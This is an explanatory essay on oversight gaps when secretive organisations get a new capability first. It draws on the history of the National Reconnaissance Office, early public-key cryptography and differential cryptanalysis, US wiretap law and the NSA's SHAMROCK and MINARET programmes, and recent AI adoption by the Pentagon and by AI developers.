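# Oversight Gaps When the Least Accountable Users Get a New Capability First

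## What is an oversight gap, and who counts as an unaccountable first user?

An oversight gap is a use of a capability that no outside body has the knowledge, legal power or means to check. A gap can open when one organisation, the first user, uses a new capability before others have it. First users include intelligence agencies, special forces, police units and, more recently, companies that run their own artificial intelligence (AI) models internally before anyone outside has seen them. The early adopter period is the time between the first operational use and the first effective outside check. For the office that runs the United States' spy satellites, it lasted about fifteen years by one measure and thirty-three by another.

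Using a new capability first becomes a problem when the organisation doing so answers to very few people. Being first is not wrong in itself, and governments often have good reason to keep a capability secret, because an adversary who learns of it can hide from it or attack it.

### Accountability and secrecy

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens uses "accountability" for a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a committee or an auditor. This is narrower than the everyday sense, which is little more than responsibility. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum must be able to learn the facts, question the actor, demand reasons, pass judgement and impose consequences.

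Each of those abilities depends on the one before it. When secrecy keeps the facts from overseers, they cannot use the other two powers, even though they still formally hold them. A committee that has never heard of a programme cannot ask what it is for, and will not cut its budget over a fault nobody has reported. A judge can exclude evidence from an unlawful phone tracker only after learning that the police used one.

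An unaccountable first user is one that uses a new capability while no outside forum can do all three things. This is a matter of degree, and it does not mean that the user is lawless or badly run. An agency with strict internal rules that reports faithfully to a president can still fit the description.

### The overseers

Legislative committees control money and can summon witnesses. In the US Congress, the main ones overseeing secret work are the two intelligence committees. The Senate created its committee in May 1976 and the House in July 1977, according to *Congress and the National Reconnaissance Office* (Laurie, 2001), a history the satellite office itself published. For the most sensitive operations, a president may brief only the Gang of Eight, who are the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee.

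Courts authorise some searches in advance and judge others afterwards. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does this in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Inspectors general investigate the government body they sit in and report both to its head and to the legislature; the Federalist Society describes them as the agencies' internal audit officers. Independent boards review programmes from outside the agency, though some are less independent than others. President Eisenhower set up a board of civilian consultants on intelligence in 1956, and Laurie describes such boards as Eisenhower's main defence against congressional oversight. Journalists and their informants cannot compel anyone to answer, but they have sometimes supplied the facts that the other overseers used.

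### Four dates

Four dates make it possible to compare one case with another:

- **First use:** the day the capability, or the practice in dispute, goes into operation.
- **First outside knowledge:** the day someone outside the organisation, with standing to ask questions, learns of it.
- **First binding rule:** the day a law, order or judgment limits it.
- **First enforced remedy:** the day somebody loses money, evidence, a post or a permission because of it.

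A long wait between use and outside knowledge points to secrecy. A long wait between that knowledge and a rule suggests that the law was missing or that the overseers were reluctant, and a long wait after the rule suggests that nobody enforced it. The date of outside knowledge needs the most care, because a few cleared legislators, a full committee and the public may learn of the same thing decades apart.

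### The National Reconnaissance Office

Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, established the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) on 6 September 1961 to run the country's reconnaissance satellites. The Navy and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had flown their first the year before. The government had a serious reason to hide the work. Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and *Out of the Black* (Richelson, 2008) says that President Kennedy and his advisers feared similar attacks on any satellite programme that Washington acknowledged publicly.

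People outside the office learned of it gradually. Melvin Laird, a congressman who later became secretary of defense, recalled that at first only five members of the House Appropriations Committee knew of the office and its funding. The subcommittees that nominally supervised intelligence met about five times a year in the 1960s, for a few hours, and most of their staff had no clearance. The New York Times mentioned the office in passing on 22 January 1971, and The Washington Post published a full article on 9 December 1973, after a slip in a congressional report. The government did not publicly admit that the office existed until 18 September 1992. Richelson cites memos from 1979, written for a plan of the CIA's director, which had already concluded that the office's name no longer met the test for classification.

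By 1977 the office had two permanent committees reviewing its plans and budgets. They still missed two large things.

One was a headquarters building in Chantilly, Virginia. The NRO bought the land in November 1990, with a subsidiary of the contractor Rockwell International posing as the owner. That September, it had told the chairman of the Senate committee that it planned to bring all its staff together in one place. Moreno (2015), in *Westfields*, counts 22 letters from the office's director to the committees about the project. But the NRO spread the costs over several years in the "base" of its budget, a general sum for running the organisation. According to the hearing record, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995), a briefing in November 1992 gave the committee's staff a price of $175 per square foot but no total. They had to work out for themselves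 that 1.06 million square feet would cost about $186 million. In 1994 the committee's auditors obtained a chart showing a budget of $347 million, and when President Clinton declassified the project that August, the figure was $310 million.

*Huge Spy Office Sneaks Up on Senators* (1994), an Associated Press report printed in the Los Angeles Times, overstated the case when it described the complex as unknown to the office's overseers in Congress. At the hearing, John Warner, the committee's vice chairman, said that its members knew about the building but not its scope or cost. The chairman, Dennis DeConcini, conceded that "we should have asked more questions." In a speech to the U.S. House of Representatives (1994), Dan Glickman, who chaired the House committee, rejected the charge of deception.

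A joint team from the Defense Department and the CIA reviewed the project and reported in November 1994. It found no intent to mislead Congress and considered the cost per square foot reasonable. It also concluded that the NRO had ignored budgeting guidelines, that nobody independent had reviewed how much space the office needed, and that the building had room for 500 to 1,000 more people. The reviewers came from the two bodies that jointly ran the NRO, and Moreno wrote for the office's own research centre, so their verdict on intent deserves some caution. But it fits DeConcini's admission. The committee had most of the information and never put it together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Get Smarter* called the affair a textbook example of unnecessary secrecy blocking oversight, which is fair but incomplete, because inattention also contributed.

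The conference report on the intelligence act for fiscal 1991 had already made the NRO's purchases of land and buildings subject to the committees' approval. Warner complained that the NRO had never sought specific approval for this project. In August 1994 the Senate capped the whole project at $310 million and withheld $50 million until the executive branch finished its review, as DeConcini explained in the debate on the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995* (1994). The cap matched the price the government had announced that same week, so it prevented further increases but did not lower the price. Congress also began to require a separate budget line for any intelligence construction project above $750,000.

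The committees also missed the NRO's unspent funds. Its programme offices routinely carried these into later years, which was legal and useful for satellites that take years to build. But each office kept its own books, and between 1991 and 1995 none routinely reported its balances to the comptroller at headquarters. The July 1995 estimate of the total was $1.7 billion, which a fuller review raised to $3.7 billion. In Aviation Week's *NRO Lost Track Of $4 Billion*, a senior official said the agency had not known the money was there.

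The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that a CIA inquiry found nothing illegal, and Senator Robert Kerrey later said that no funds had been lost or misspent. The office still got a new director, a new deputy and a new chief financial officer, and lost about $2 billion of its funding, $820 million of which went to operations in Bosnia. Laurie attributes that transfer to Congress, whereas Aviation Week's *Senate panel sees NRO forward funding larger than expected* attributes it to the Defense Department. The Department of Defense Inspector General inspected the office's management and made at least 37 recommendations.

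| | The office itself | Its headquarters | Its unspent funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | September 1961 | November 1990 (land bought) | 1991 or earlier |
| First outside knowledge | 1961 (five House members); 1971 (press) | September 1990 (the plan); mid-1994 (the full cost) | July 1995 |
| First binding rule | 1976–77 (committees with power over its budget) | Fiscal 1991 on paper; August 1994 in practice | 1996 (new accounting methods) |
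| First enforced remedy | August 1994 | August 1994 ($50 million withheld) | By early 1996 (about $2 billion removed) |

The length of the early adopter period depends on what counts as an effective check. If permanent committees with power over the budget are enough, the period ended in 1976, after about fifteen years. If the check must have caught something and led to consequences for the office, it lasted until 1994. The stricter reading is better because the committees missed so much between those dates. Both disputes concerned money, though, and neither revealed any misuse of the satellites.

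### Three kinds of gap

Sometimes no law fits the tool or the activity. The National Security Act of 1947, which set up the CIA, gave Congress no firm role in overseeing intelligence. The CIA could pay for the U-2 from "unvouchered" funds, which its director could spend without telling Congress what the money bought. Fewer than 350 people knew of the aircraft before the Soviet Union shot one down. The officials who didn't tell the rest of Congress about it had no duty to do so, and only a new law can close that kind of gap.

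In other cases the law is adequate, but the overseer does not know what the agency is doing. The headquarters is a mild example because the facts were available but scattered. The unspent billions are a more severe example because even the NRO's director did not know the total, so the committees could not have learned it by asking. Audits and detailed reporting duties help with this problem, but more legal authority does not.

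Finally, an overseer may know something but be unable to act on it. A legislator who hears a secret alone may have no cleared staff to analyse it and no permission to discuss it with colleagues. It is hard to tell from outside whether an overseer is unable or unwilling to act. Senator Leverett Saltonstall said there were subjects he would rather not have information about. Lucien Nedzi, who chaired a House subcommittee on intelligence, learned of certain CIA misdeeds in 1973 but neither told the full House nor acted on them. Robert Gates, a later director of the CIA, said the machinery for oversight had existed before the 1970s but Congress lacked interest in using it. Laurie suggests this was partly because secret work won no votes at home, the technology was hard for a layman to follow, and most members trusted the men who ran the agencies. Members introduced more than two hundred resolutions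 to strengthen oversight between 1947 and 1974, but few were serious.

A single case can change from one kind of gap to another. In the 1970s, Congress gave itself enough authority to oversee the NRO, but it lacked the facts it needed for at least another fifteen years.

### Two ideas from theory

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980 what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, when society can still control a technology, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*), because people have invested money in the technology and built habits and other systems around it. Collingridge's remedies included keeping several options open and managing how deeply any one became entrenched.

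The dilemma is worse when the first user is secret, because the people who might impose control stay ignorant for longer while the technology becomes entrenched. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, notes that a technology's early effects may be known only to the people closely involved in developing it. Those people keep learning while their overseers don't. For example, by the time senators grasped the size of the NRO's headquarters, contractors had put up four towers.

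The argument against early control is that it can stifle a capability before anyone knows its worth. Jimmie Hill, for years the NRO's deputy director, credited its technical successes to small groups that worked informally, without the usual specifications and regulations. In 2000 a commission led by two members of Congress took a similar view and proposed a new, more secret office inside the NRO, exempt from many procurement rules. It argued that publicity had helped adversaries learn to hide from satellites. That is a strong reason to conceal what a satellite can see, but it has little bearing on whether to conceal the cost of an office block.

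The other idea is about how legislatures discover problems. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished "police patrols", in which Congress routinely inspects agencies for problems, from "fire alarms", in which it waits for aggrieved people to complain. They defended fire alarms on the grounds that patrols are expensive and mostly find nothing, whereas people with a grievance do the searching at their own expense. A Congress that seems idle may therefore still be doing its job. Hall and Miler (2008) restate the premise that disaffected interests will invariably raise the alarm.

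For that to work, the people affected must know that something has happened to them and who did it. The target of a secret wiretap knows neither. When a programme is secret, an insider or a reporter has to raise the alarm, which can happen very late. On 22 December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in The New York Times on illegal domestic spying by the CIA. His report set off inquiries that led to the permanent intelligence committees, and some of the conduct those inquiries examined went back twenty years.

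The discovery of the NRO's headquarters was closer to a patrol, since DeConcini and Warner had asked their staff to survey every facility the intelligence agencies owned. Chance may also have played a part. Moreno cites a magazine account in which a Senate staff member, driving to Dulles Airport in January 1994, saw the construction site and was astonished by its size, though he already knew from a briefing that there were four buildings.

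## Do secretive organisations really get new capabilities first?

The National Reconnaissance Office had spy satellites before almost anyone else because the US government built them in secret. One well-documented case doesn't show that secretive organisations usually get new capabilities first. They have sometimes been many years ahead of the public in cryptography, but the Pentagon gave most of its staff AI chatbots about three years after the public got them. Whether an organisation gets a capability first depends largely on how it gets it, and there are four main ways.

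### Four routes to being first

Some organisations build a capability themselves, in secret. They need money that outsiders cannot easily trace, like the unvouchered funds that paid for the U-2, and a problem urgent enough to justify spending it. They also need people who will not publish. *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, by James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, explains why secrecy comes naturally to cryptographers. Most scientists want to publish first because a discovery gains value by spreading, whereas a cryptographer's work is worth most when adversaries know least about it.

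Others buy a capability on terms that few outsiders see. Most US government contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, but Congress lets some agencies use "other transaction agreements", which generally fall outside it. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the Defense Department signed such agreements with four leading AI companies in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. These agreements suit companies that worry about losing their intellectual property, waiting too long for an award or setting up special accounts for the government. GAO had earlier found that they carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts. Those four deals are public, but a company selling a surveillance tool has more reason to want a discreet first customer, since publicity helps the tool's targets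 avoid it.

An organisation can also get access to a capability before its release, usually because the developer wants somebody to test it. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA) examined a cipher from IBM before the government adopted it. A 2026 executive order encourages AI developers to submit powerful new models for a 30-day government review before public release (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). Early access can also give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic has given selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws.

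Finally, a developer can keep a new model for its own use. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, noted that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. They welcome the safety testing that takes up some of that time. But a company also has a commercial reason to hold back a model that can write software or do research, because selling it would give competitors the same help. In August 2025 OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's leading mathematics competition but was still months from release. Google's engineers had a coding assistant, trained on company data, that nobody outside could use. An internal tool also has no outside customers who might raise a "fire alarm" about it.

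### Public-key cryptography

Ordinary encryption locks and unlocks a message with the same secret key, so the two sides must share the key before they can write to each other securely. By the 1960s Britain's armed forces needed vast numbers of keys, which had become hard to manage. Hannigan (2016) said in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as director of GCHQ, that the cost of distributing keys securely prompted Ellis to look for alternatives.

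Ellis had assumed, like everyone else, that secure messages were impossible without a shared secret. Then he read a wartime Bell Telephone report describing a phone call in which the recipient added noise to the line and subtracted it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, and the caller needed no key. Ellis saw that this worked because the recipient took part in the encryption. In bed one night he wondered whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and within minutes he had a proof that it could.

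In what people now call public-key cryptography, the recipient makes two related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Ellis's proof, which he circulated inside GCHQ in January 1970, relied on lookup tables far too large to build. He was weak in number theory and left the practical version to colleagues.

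In November 1973, Clifford Cocks found a way to encrypt messages without first sharing a secret key. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, divides the result by N and sends back the remainder. The recipient can reverse this using P and Q, which are impractical for anyone else to work out from N if the primes are large enough.

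Malcolm Williamson proposed a different scheme two months later, and afterwards a simpler one for agreeing on a key. Two people start with a public number x and agree on a second number to divide by. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder of xᵃ after that division, and the other picks a secret number b and sends the remainder of xᵇ. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and takes the remainder again. Both get the remainder of xᵃᵇ, which they can use as a key without ever having sent it.

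Outside government, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general idea in June 1976. That November they published a key exchange almost identical to Williamson's. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the RSA algorithm, of which Cocks's method is a special case. GCHQ said nothing in public about its own work until December 1997, and it released Ellis's original papers in 2016.

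GCHQ itself claims to have been first, but there is support for the claim. Schneier reported in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts believed it. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history from the NSA's historical centre, quotes an internal NSA memo of October 1976 that already referred to Williamson's secret 1974 paper. In the memo, Andrew Arenth concluded that the method was "a 'SECRET' no longer."

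GCHQ was ahead of outside researchers, but by less than the 28 years between Ellis's paper and its disclosure. Outsiders caught up with the idea in about six years and with Cocks's method in less than three and a half. They also did things that GCHQ had not. The first public scheme based on the "knapsack problem", a puzzle about which numbers in a list add up to a given total, surprised the agency, though such schemes later proved weak. In July 1976 Ellis wrote that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their proposal work, but they managed it a month later.

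It is also unclear whether GCHQ used its discovery in those years. Hannigan said the cost of computing made early development difficult, and Ellis deliberately left out specific applications. Outsiders therefore cannot tell when the early adopter period began, or whether it began before the method became public.

### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977 to protect its unclassified data. DES mixes each 64-bit block of text with a secret 56-bit key over sixteen rounds. In every round, eight small lookup tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four.

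An attacker who tries to follow a single message through these rounds soon loses track of it, because the unknown key changes the input to every S-box. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker instead encrypts two messages with a chosen difference between them. The same key acts on both, so it cancels out when the attacker compares them, leaving only the difference. S-boxes turn some differences into others unusually often. For one input difference in DES, only eight of the sixteen possible output differences can occur, and one of those occurs a quarter of the time. With enough pairs, an attacker will find some that followed the most likely path through the rounds, and can use them to work out parts of the key.

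Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". After discussions with the NSA, the team kept secret both the method and how it had designed the S-boxes. Publishing the design reasons would have exposed a technique that worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

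Some of the ideas became public in 1988, in an attack on FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon followed with several papers. The lead had lasted about sixteen years, during which designers who didn't know the method had no warning that their ciphers might be vulnerable to it.

| | Known inside | Published outside | Lead | Inside work disclosed |
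|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | About 6½ years | December 1997 |
| Cocks's method, later RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | About 3½ years | December 1997 |
| Williamson's simpler key exchange | August 1976 on paper, earlier in talk | November 1976 | At least 3 months | December 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years | Early 1990s |

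### Agencies that come late

These leads date from a time when, according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), the NSA had something close to a monopoly on serious expertise in codes. No agency has held that position in AI. Commercial chatbots reached the public in late 2022, about three years before the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil in December 2025. This portal, meant to bring such models to more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors, opened with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026, with approval for sensitive but unclassified data.

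Even then, the staff did not have everything the public had. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted an official who pays for Anthropic's Claude at home and said they get as much done with it in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but the official gave specific reasons for it. Users of GenAI.mil could not build agents, connect other software to the models or use the models inside an email inbox.

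The White House also sees security agencies as lagging behind the public. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing and close the "capability gap" between the public and their own workforce. Small Wars Journal read this as a tacit admission that classification and procurement had left the military behind. Trump was blaming his predecessors' bureaucracy and arguing for faster adoption, so he had a reason to stress the delay.

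GAO, which had less of a stake in the matter, heard similar complaints from officials at five departments and agencies, including the Defense Department. It also examined 13 AI purchases in depth. Officials at all five said that the usual purchasing time frames were a poor fit for the speed of AI development. Staff on an Army project said that the traditional approach, in which an agency develops a system for five years and then maintains it, did not suit AI. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that an ordinary contract could take two years to award, by which time the product was no longer innovative. GAO did not choose the 13 purchases as a representative sample, and Veterans Affairs is not a particularly secretive organisation. In a separate letter to Congress that June, GAO (2026) called the Defense Department "alarmingly slow in delivering capabilities", but it was writing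 about weapon programmes.

Some of this delay comes from deliberate checks. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT reached the Pentagon's portal only after months of security testing. Skipping steps can weaken later oversight. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency needed an AI tool quickly, so they bought it through an existing contract that did not let them require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

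The lag can also close quickly. By early July 2026, about seven months after the announcement, GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). And an organisation can be behind overall while one part is well ahead. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), published two weeks before ChatGPT arrived on the general portal, reported that US Central Command used Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Maven, a Palantir military system. Claude was already on public sale, so Central Command was not the first to use it. But few other customers could have used it to help run a war, and a check designed for office chatbots would not cover that use.

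### The selection problem

We cannot tell from the known cases how often secretive organisations get new capabilities first or how long their leads usually last, because we know only of the cases that somebody leaked, declassified or rediscovered.

Ellis wrote that agencies normally disclose such secrets only once they can gain nothing more from keeping them. Both cryptographic cases fit this pattern. GCHQ came forward two decades after academics had published the same methods. When Diffie met Ellis in 1982 and asked how he had invented the method, Ellis replied that Diffie had done that, and said he could not discuss such matters. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, noted that Coppersmith disclosed IBM's earlier knowledge shortly before their book went to the publishers. If nobody outside had found these techniques, the agencies would have had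 every reason to stay silent.

Techniques that are still secret are missing from the public record, which distorts any average of how long agencies stay ahead. Suppose an agency has ten secret techniques, and outsiders rediscover four of them after five years each. The public record will show an average lead of five years, however long the other six last. Short leads can also go unrecorded if an agency is only a few months ahead and never thinks it worth mentioning. Failed secret projects can stay hidden too, and agencies would look less inventive if those were known.

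Leaks and official disclosures are probably skewed in different directions. People tend to leak when they think something is wrong, so leaked cases will overstate how often secret capabilities cause harm. Agencies prefer to declassify what is harmless or does them credit. The evidence that agencies are slow is also incomplete, because auditors and reporters see unclassified systems more easily. GAO consulted a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities to choose its Defense Department cases, and the public cannot see how many of those activities were ahead of anything on the market.

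### Being first and doing harm

A secret lead can benefit the public, as with DES. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) followed an inquiry into claims that the NSA had weakened the cipher or built in a secret way to break it. After interviewing government and private scientists and reviewing more than 200 pages of documents, the committee's staff concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design.

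Dickie George, a senior NSA official who had helped to evaluate DES, told a conference in 2011 that the agency had the S-boxes changed to make them stronger. This is hard to fully reconcile with the committee's finding that IBM made all the pertinent decisions. George admitted that the evaluation teams' notes did not all agree.

The best evidence that the S-boxes were strong came from outsiders. When Biham and Shamir applied differential cryptanalysis to DES, they estimated that an attacker would need well over 100 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted by a machine holding the secret key. Coppersmith considered that infeasible. The people who kept the technique secret had protected the banks and government offices that relied on the cipher.

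According to the committee, however, the NSA also convinced IBM that a shorter key would do. This made DES easier to break by brute force, which means trying every key in turn. One scientist argued at a 1976 workshop that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do this within a day. Most of the scientists the committee consulted thought DES would be safe for at least five to ten years, and the committee said it could not settle the argument itself.

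Secrecy also left honest work open to suspicion. At a second workshop, in 1977, participants judged DES sound but complained that they could not assess it fully because IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM said the NSA had asked it not to discuss them. Rumours of a hidden trapdoor continued for years, and Coppersmith said he published in 1994 partly to dispel them.

Losing its monopoly did the NSA less damage than it had feared. In 1979 Robert Kibler, one of its mathematicians, warned that public-key methods would hamper the analysts who read foreign communications and erode the agency's technical advantage. According to Bomgardner's history, the agency kept doing its job successfully, often with help from outside academics. That is an in-house assessment, but George also said that the NSA benefited greatly from outsiders' efforts to break DES.

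Secretive organisations do not generally get new capabilities first. They can get years ahead of everyone else when they employ most of the experts in a field and have something to lose by publishing, as GCHQ and the NSA did in the cryptography of the early 1970s. Private companies are now in that position in AI. GAO cites Stanford researchers who found that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023. A government agency that wants to be ahead of the public in AI will usually have to buy or borrow a model from one of those companies, which will have had it first.

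## What happened when the law did not fit new interception tools?

American courts and legislators took fifty years, from 1928 to 1978, to bring most electronic eavesdropping inside the United States under a judge's control. Each rule they made covered only some government users. The NSA, which had the most powerful equipment, stayed outside these rules the longest. For thirty years the agency and its predecessors collected international telegrams from private companies, and no court ever decided whether that was legal.

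### Taps without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches and seizures, and it usually requires the police to get a warrant from a judge first. In the 1920s, federal Prohibition agents tapped the telephones of a bootlegging ring led by Roy Olmstead, without a warrant and without entering anyone's property. In *Olmstead et al. v. United States* (1928), a majority of the Supreme Court held that this was not a search, reasoning that the agents had taken no physical object and that telephone wires were no more part of a house than the highways they ran along. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. According to the National Constitution Center, he wanted the Court to protect at least as much privacy as Americans had in the founding era, whatever the technology.

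After that, an agency's own rules were the only restraint. The *Final Report* (1976) of the Senate's Church Committee describes how much those rules differed. The Bureau of Investigation, later the FBI, banned wiretapping in its manual as "unethical", while the Bureau of Prohibition, then part of the Treasury, used it extensively. In 1930 the Prohibition agents moved to the Justice Department, which then had two bureaus with opposite policies. The attorney general let both wiretap with approval from senior officials.

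Congress passed the Communications Act of 1934, and Section 605 made it a crime to intercept a wire or radio message and divulge its contents. The Supreme Court ruled in 1937 that the ban applied to federal agents, and in 1939 that prosecutors could not use even the leads they got from a tap. But the Justice Department read the section as forbidding interception only when the contents were also divulged, and it argued that an agent who reported a conversation to a superior had not divulged it. Attorney General Robert Jackson told the House Judiciary Committee in 1941 that any person could tap a telephone and act on what he heard "with no risk of penalty", and Congress did not correct him.

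On this reading, the Act restrained investigators who needed evidence for a trial but not those who only wanted intelligence. Jackson banned all FBI wiretaps in March 1940, but President Roosevelt overruled him in May for people suspected of subversion or spying. Roosevelt argued that it would be too late to act once saboteurs had struck. He also asked Jackson to keep the taps to a minimum and, as far as possible, to foreigners. *Prepared Statement of Hon. Edward H. Levi*, which Levi gave to the Senate as attorney general in 1975, reports that the FBI installed six telephone taps in 1940 and 519 in 1945. In 1946, President Truman extended the permission to threats to domestic security.

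### Katz, the 1968 statute and Keith

In the 1960s, FBI agents in Los Angeles attached a listening device to the outside of a telephone booth that Charles Katz used to pass on betting information. They switched it on only when they expected him there, and recorded six conversations of about three minutes each. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction and no longer required physical entry for surveillance to count as a search, because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". The justices accepted that the agents had shown restraint, but objected that the agents had imposed it on themselves, with no judge to set limits in advance or to learn afterwards what they had recorded.

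A footnote left open whether national security cases needed a warrant. Justice Byron White thought approval by the president or attorney general should be enough. William Douglas replied that neither man could be neutral, because their job was to pursue spies and saboteurs and they might even be the intended victims.

In 1968 Congress required police and FBI investigators to get a judge's warrant for wiretaps in criminal cases. Congress also specified that the statute did not limit the president's constitutional power to protect the country, and the executive branch treated this as permission to keep wiretapping without warrants for national security.

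The Supreme Court rejected part of that claim in 1972, in a case known as *Keith* after the trial judge. The government had charged three people with conspiring to destroy federal property, and one of them, Plamondon, with bombing a CIA office in Michigan. Wiretaps had picked up his conversations. The attorney general had approved them without a warrant, to gather intelligence on domestic organisations. Government lawyers argued that judges lacked the knowledge to assess such threats and that telling judges and their staff would risk leaks. Justice Lewis Powell replied that judges already handled secrets in espionage cases, and that if a threat was too subtle for senior officials to explain to a court, one might doubt that they had probable cause. He also pointed out that if courts reviewed surveillance only afterwards, they would never review surveillance that did not lead to a prosecution.

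No justice dissented from the result, but the decision covered only domestic threats. The Court gave no opinion on foreign powers and their agents. An agency could still avoid the warrant rule by describing its purpose as foreign intelligence, and the NSA described nearly all its work that way. Truman had created the agency in 1952 by a top secret directive. Its general counsel maintained that no statute controlled its interception work and that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when it intercepted Americans' international messages for foreign intelligence.

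### SHAMROCK

The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* gives the fullest account of what the NSA did in that gap. Wartime censorship had given military intelligence access to international telegrams, and in August 1945 the Army wanted to keep that access. It sent two representatives to New York to ask the telegraph companies for copies of foreign governments' messages. An official at ITT refused "very definitely and finally". Western Union agreed, unless the attorney general ruled the practice illegal. The representatives then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out, and its president gave in. RCA also agreed in principle.

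All three companies' lawyers had advised them to refuse, so the companies wanted the attorney general's assurance that they would not be prosecuted. The committee found no record that he gave it, but the collection began within weeks. In 1947 the companies asked again. Secretary of Defense James Forrestal, speaking for the president, assured ITT and RCA that they would not be prosecuted, but warned that he could not bind his successors.

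In June 1948 Forrestal's office tried to make the arrangement lawful. It told the chairmen of both congressional judiciary committees about the government's position with the companies and asked for an amendment to section 605. A few legislators thus learned something of the collection, three years after it began. The Senate committee approved an amendment in closed session, but not unanimously, and the Defense Department did not want a floor debate. The amendment died, and the collection continued without Congress's authorisation.

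Each company handed over its messages differently. RCA gave Army staff an office where they sorted paper tapes by hand. Western Union's employees microfilmed certain foreign messages, and a courier collected the film at about four each morning. RCA and ITT supplied nearly all their international traffic.

In the early 1960s RCA began storing messages on magnetic tape, and ITT soon followed. By 1964 the NSA could sort RCA's tapes by computer and pick out any telegram that contained a chosen name. The volume of paper had probably made this impossible before. The companies had agreed to help collect foreign governments' messages. They did not know that the NSA was also reading Americans' telegrams, and they never asked what it did with the tapes. Couriers carried the tapes from New York to the NSA's headquarters in Maryland and back in a day until 1966, when the CIA rented an office in Manhattan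 for the agency, disguised as a television tape company.

Under SHAMROCK, the NSA received millions of telegrams, and its analysts read about 150,000 a month in the programme's last two or three years. Many employees knew the programme existed, but only the director, the deputy director and one manager were responsible for it. Two people held the manager's job between 1952 and 1975. Louis Tordella, the deputy director for sixteen years, believed that no president after Truman had known about the programme. He told L. Britt Snider, a lawyer for the committee, that he sometimes heard nothing about it for years.

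Western Union dropped out in 1972 after its executives discovered the arrangement. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger ended the rest of it on 15 May 1975. The NSA's reasons were that the telegrams were no longer a valuable source and the risk of exposure had grown.

### The watch lists and MINARET

The NSA searched the messages SHAMROCK supplied, and the calls and telegrams it intercepted elsewhere, for names and phrases on watch lists from other agencies. Most of the names were foreign, but in the early 1960s the FBI began adding Americans who had dealings with Cuba. The Secret Service submitted the names of presidents and other people it protected so that analysts could look for threats to them.

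The lists grew in October 1967, when the Army's intelligence chief asked the NSA whether foreign governments were influencing "peace" and "Black Power" groups. A senior NSA official called the request unprecedented. Over the next six years, agencies submitted about 1,200 American names, about 950 of them from the FBI. The people named included members of radical groups, celebrities and ordinary protesters. Between 1969 and 1973, the NSA sent out about 2,000 reports based on American names. It had destroyed its reports from before 1969.

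In July 1969 the NSA gave the work a charter and the codename MINARET. The charter classified the reports as top secret and required staff to omit serial numbers and anything that identified the NSA. The agency said these restrictions protected its sources and limited who saw Americans' messages. The Church Committee accepted that they protected sources, but concluded that they also hid the agency's part in work outside its normal mission. The NSA did not handle even its most sensitive foreign intelligence this way. Most of the intercepted messages were personal and harmless. One was about a peace concert, and in another a supporter of the Vietnam War invited speakers to a rally.

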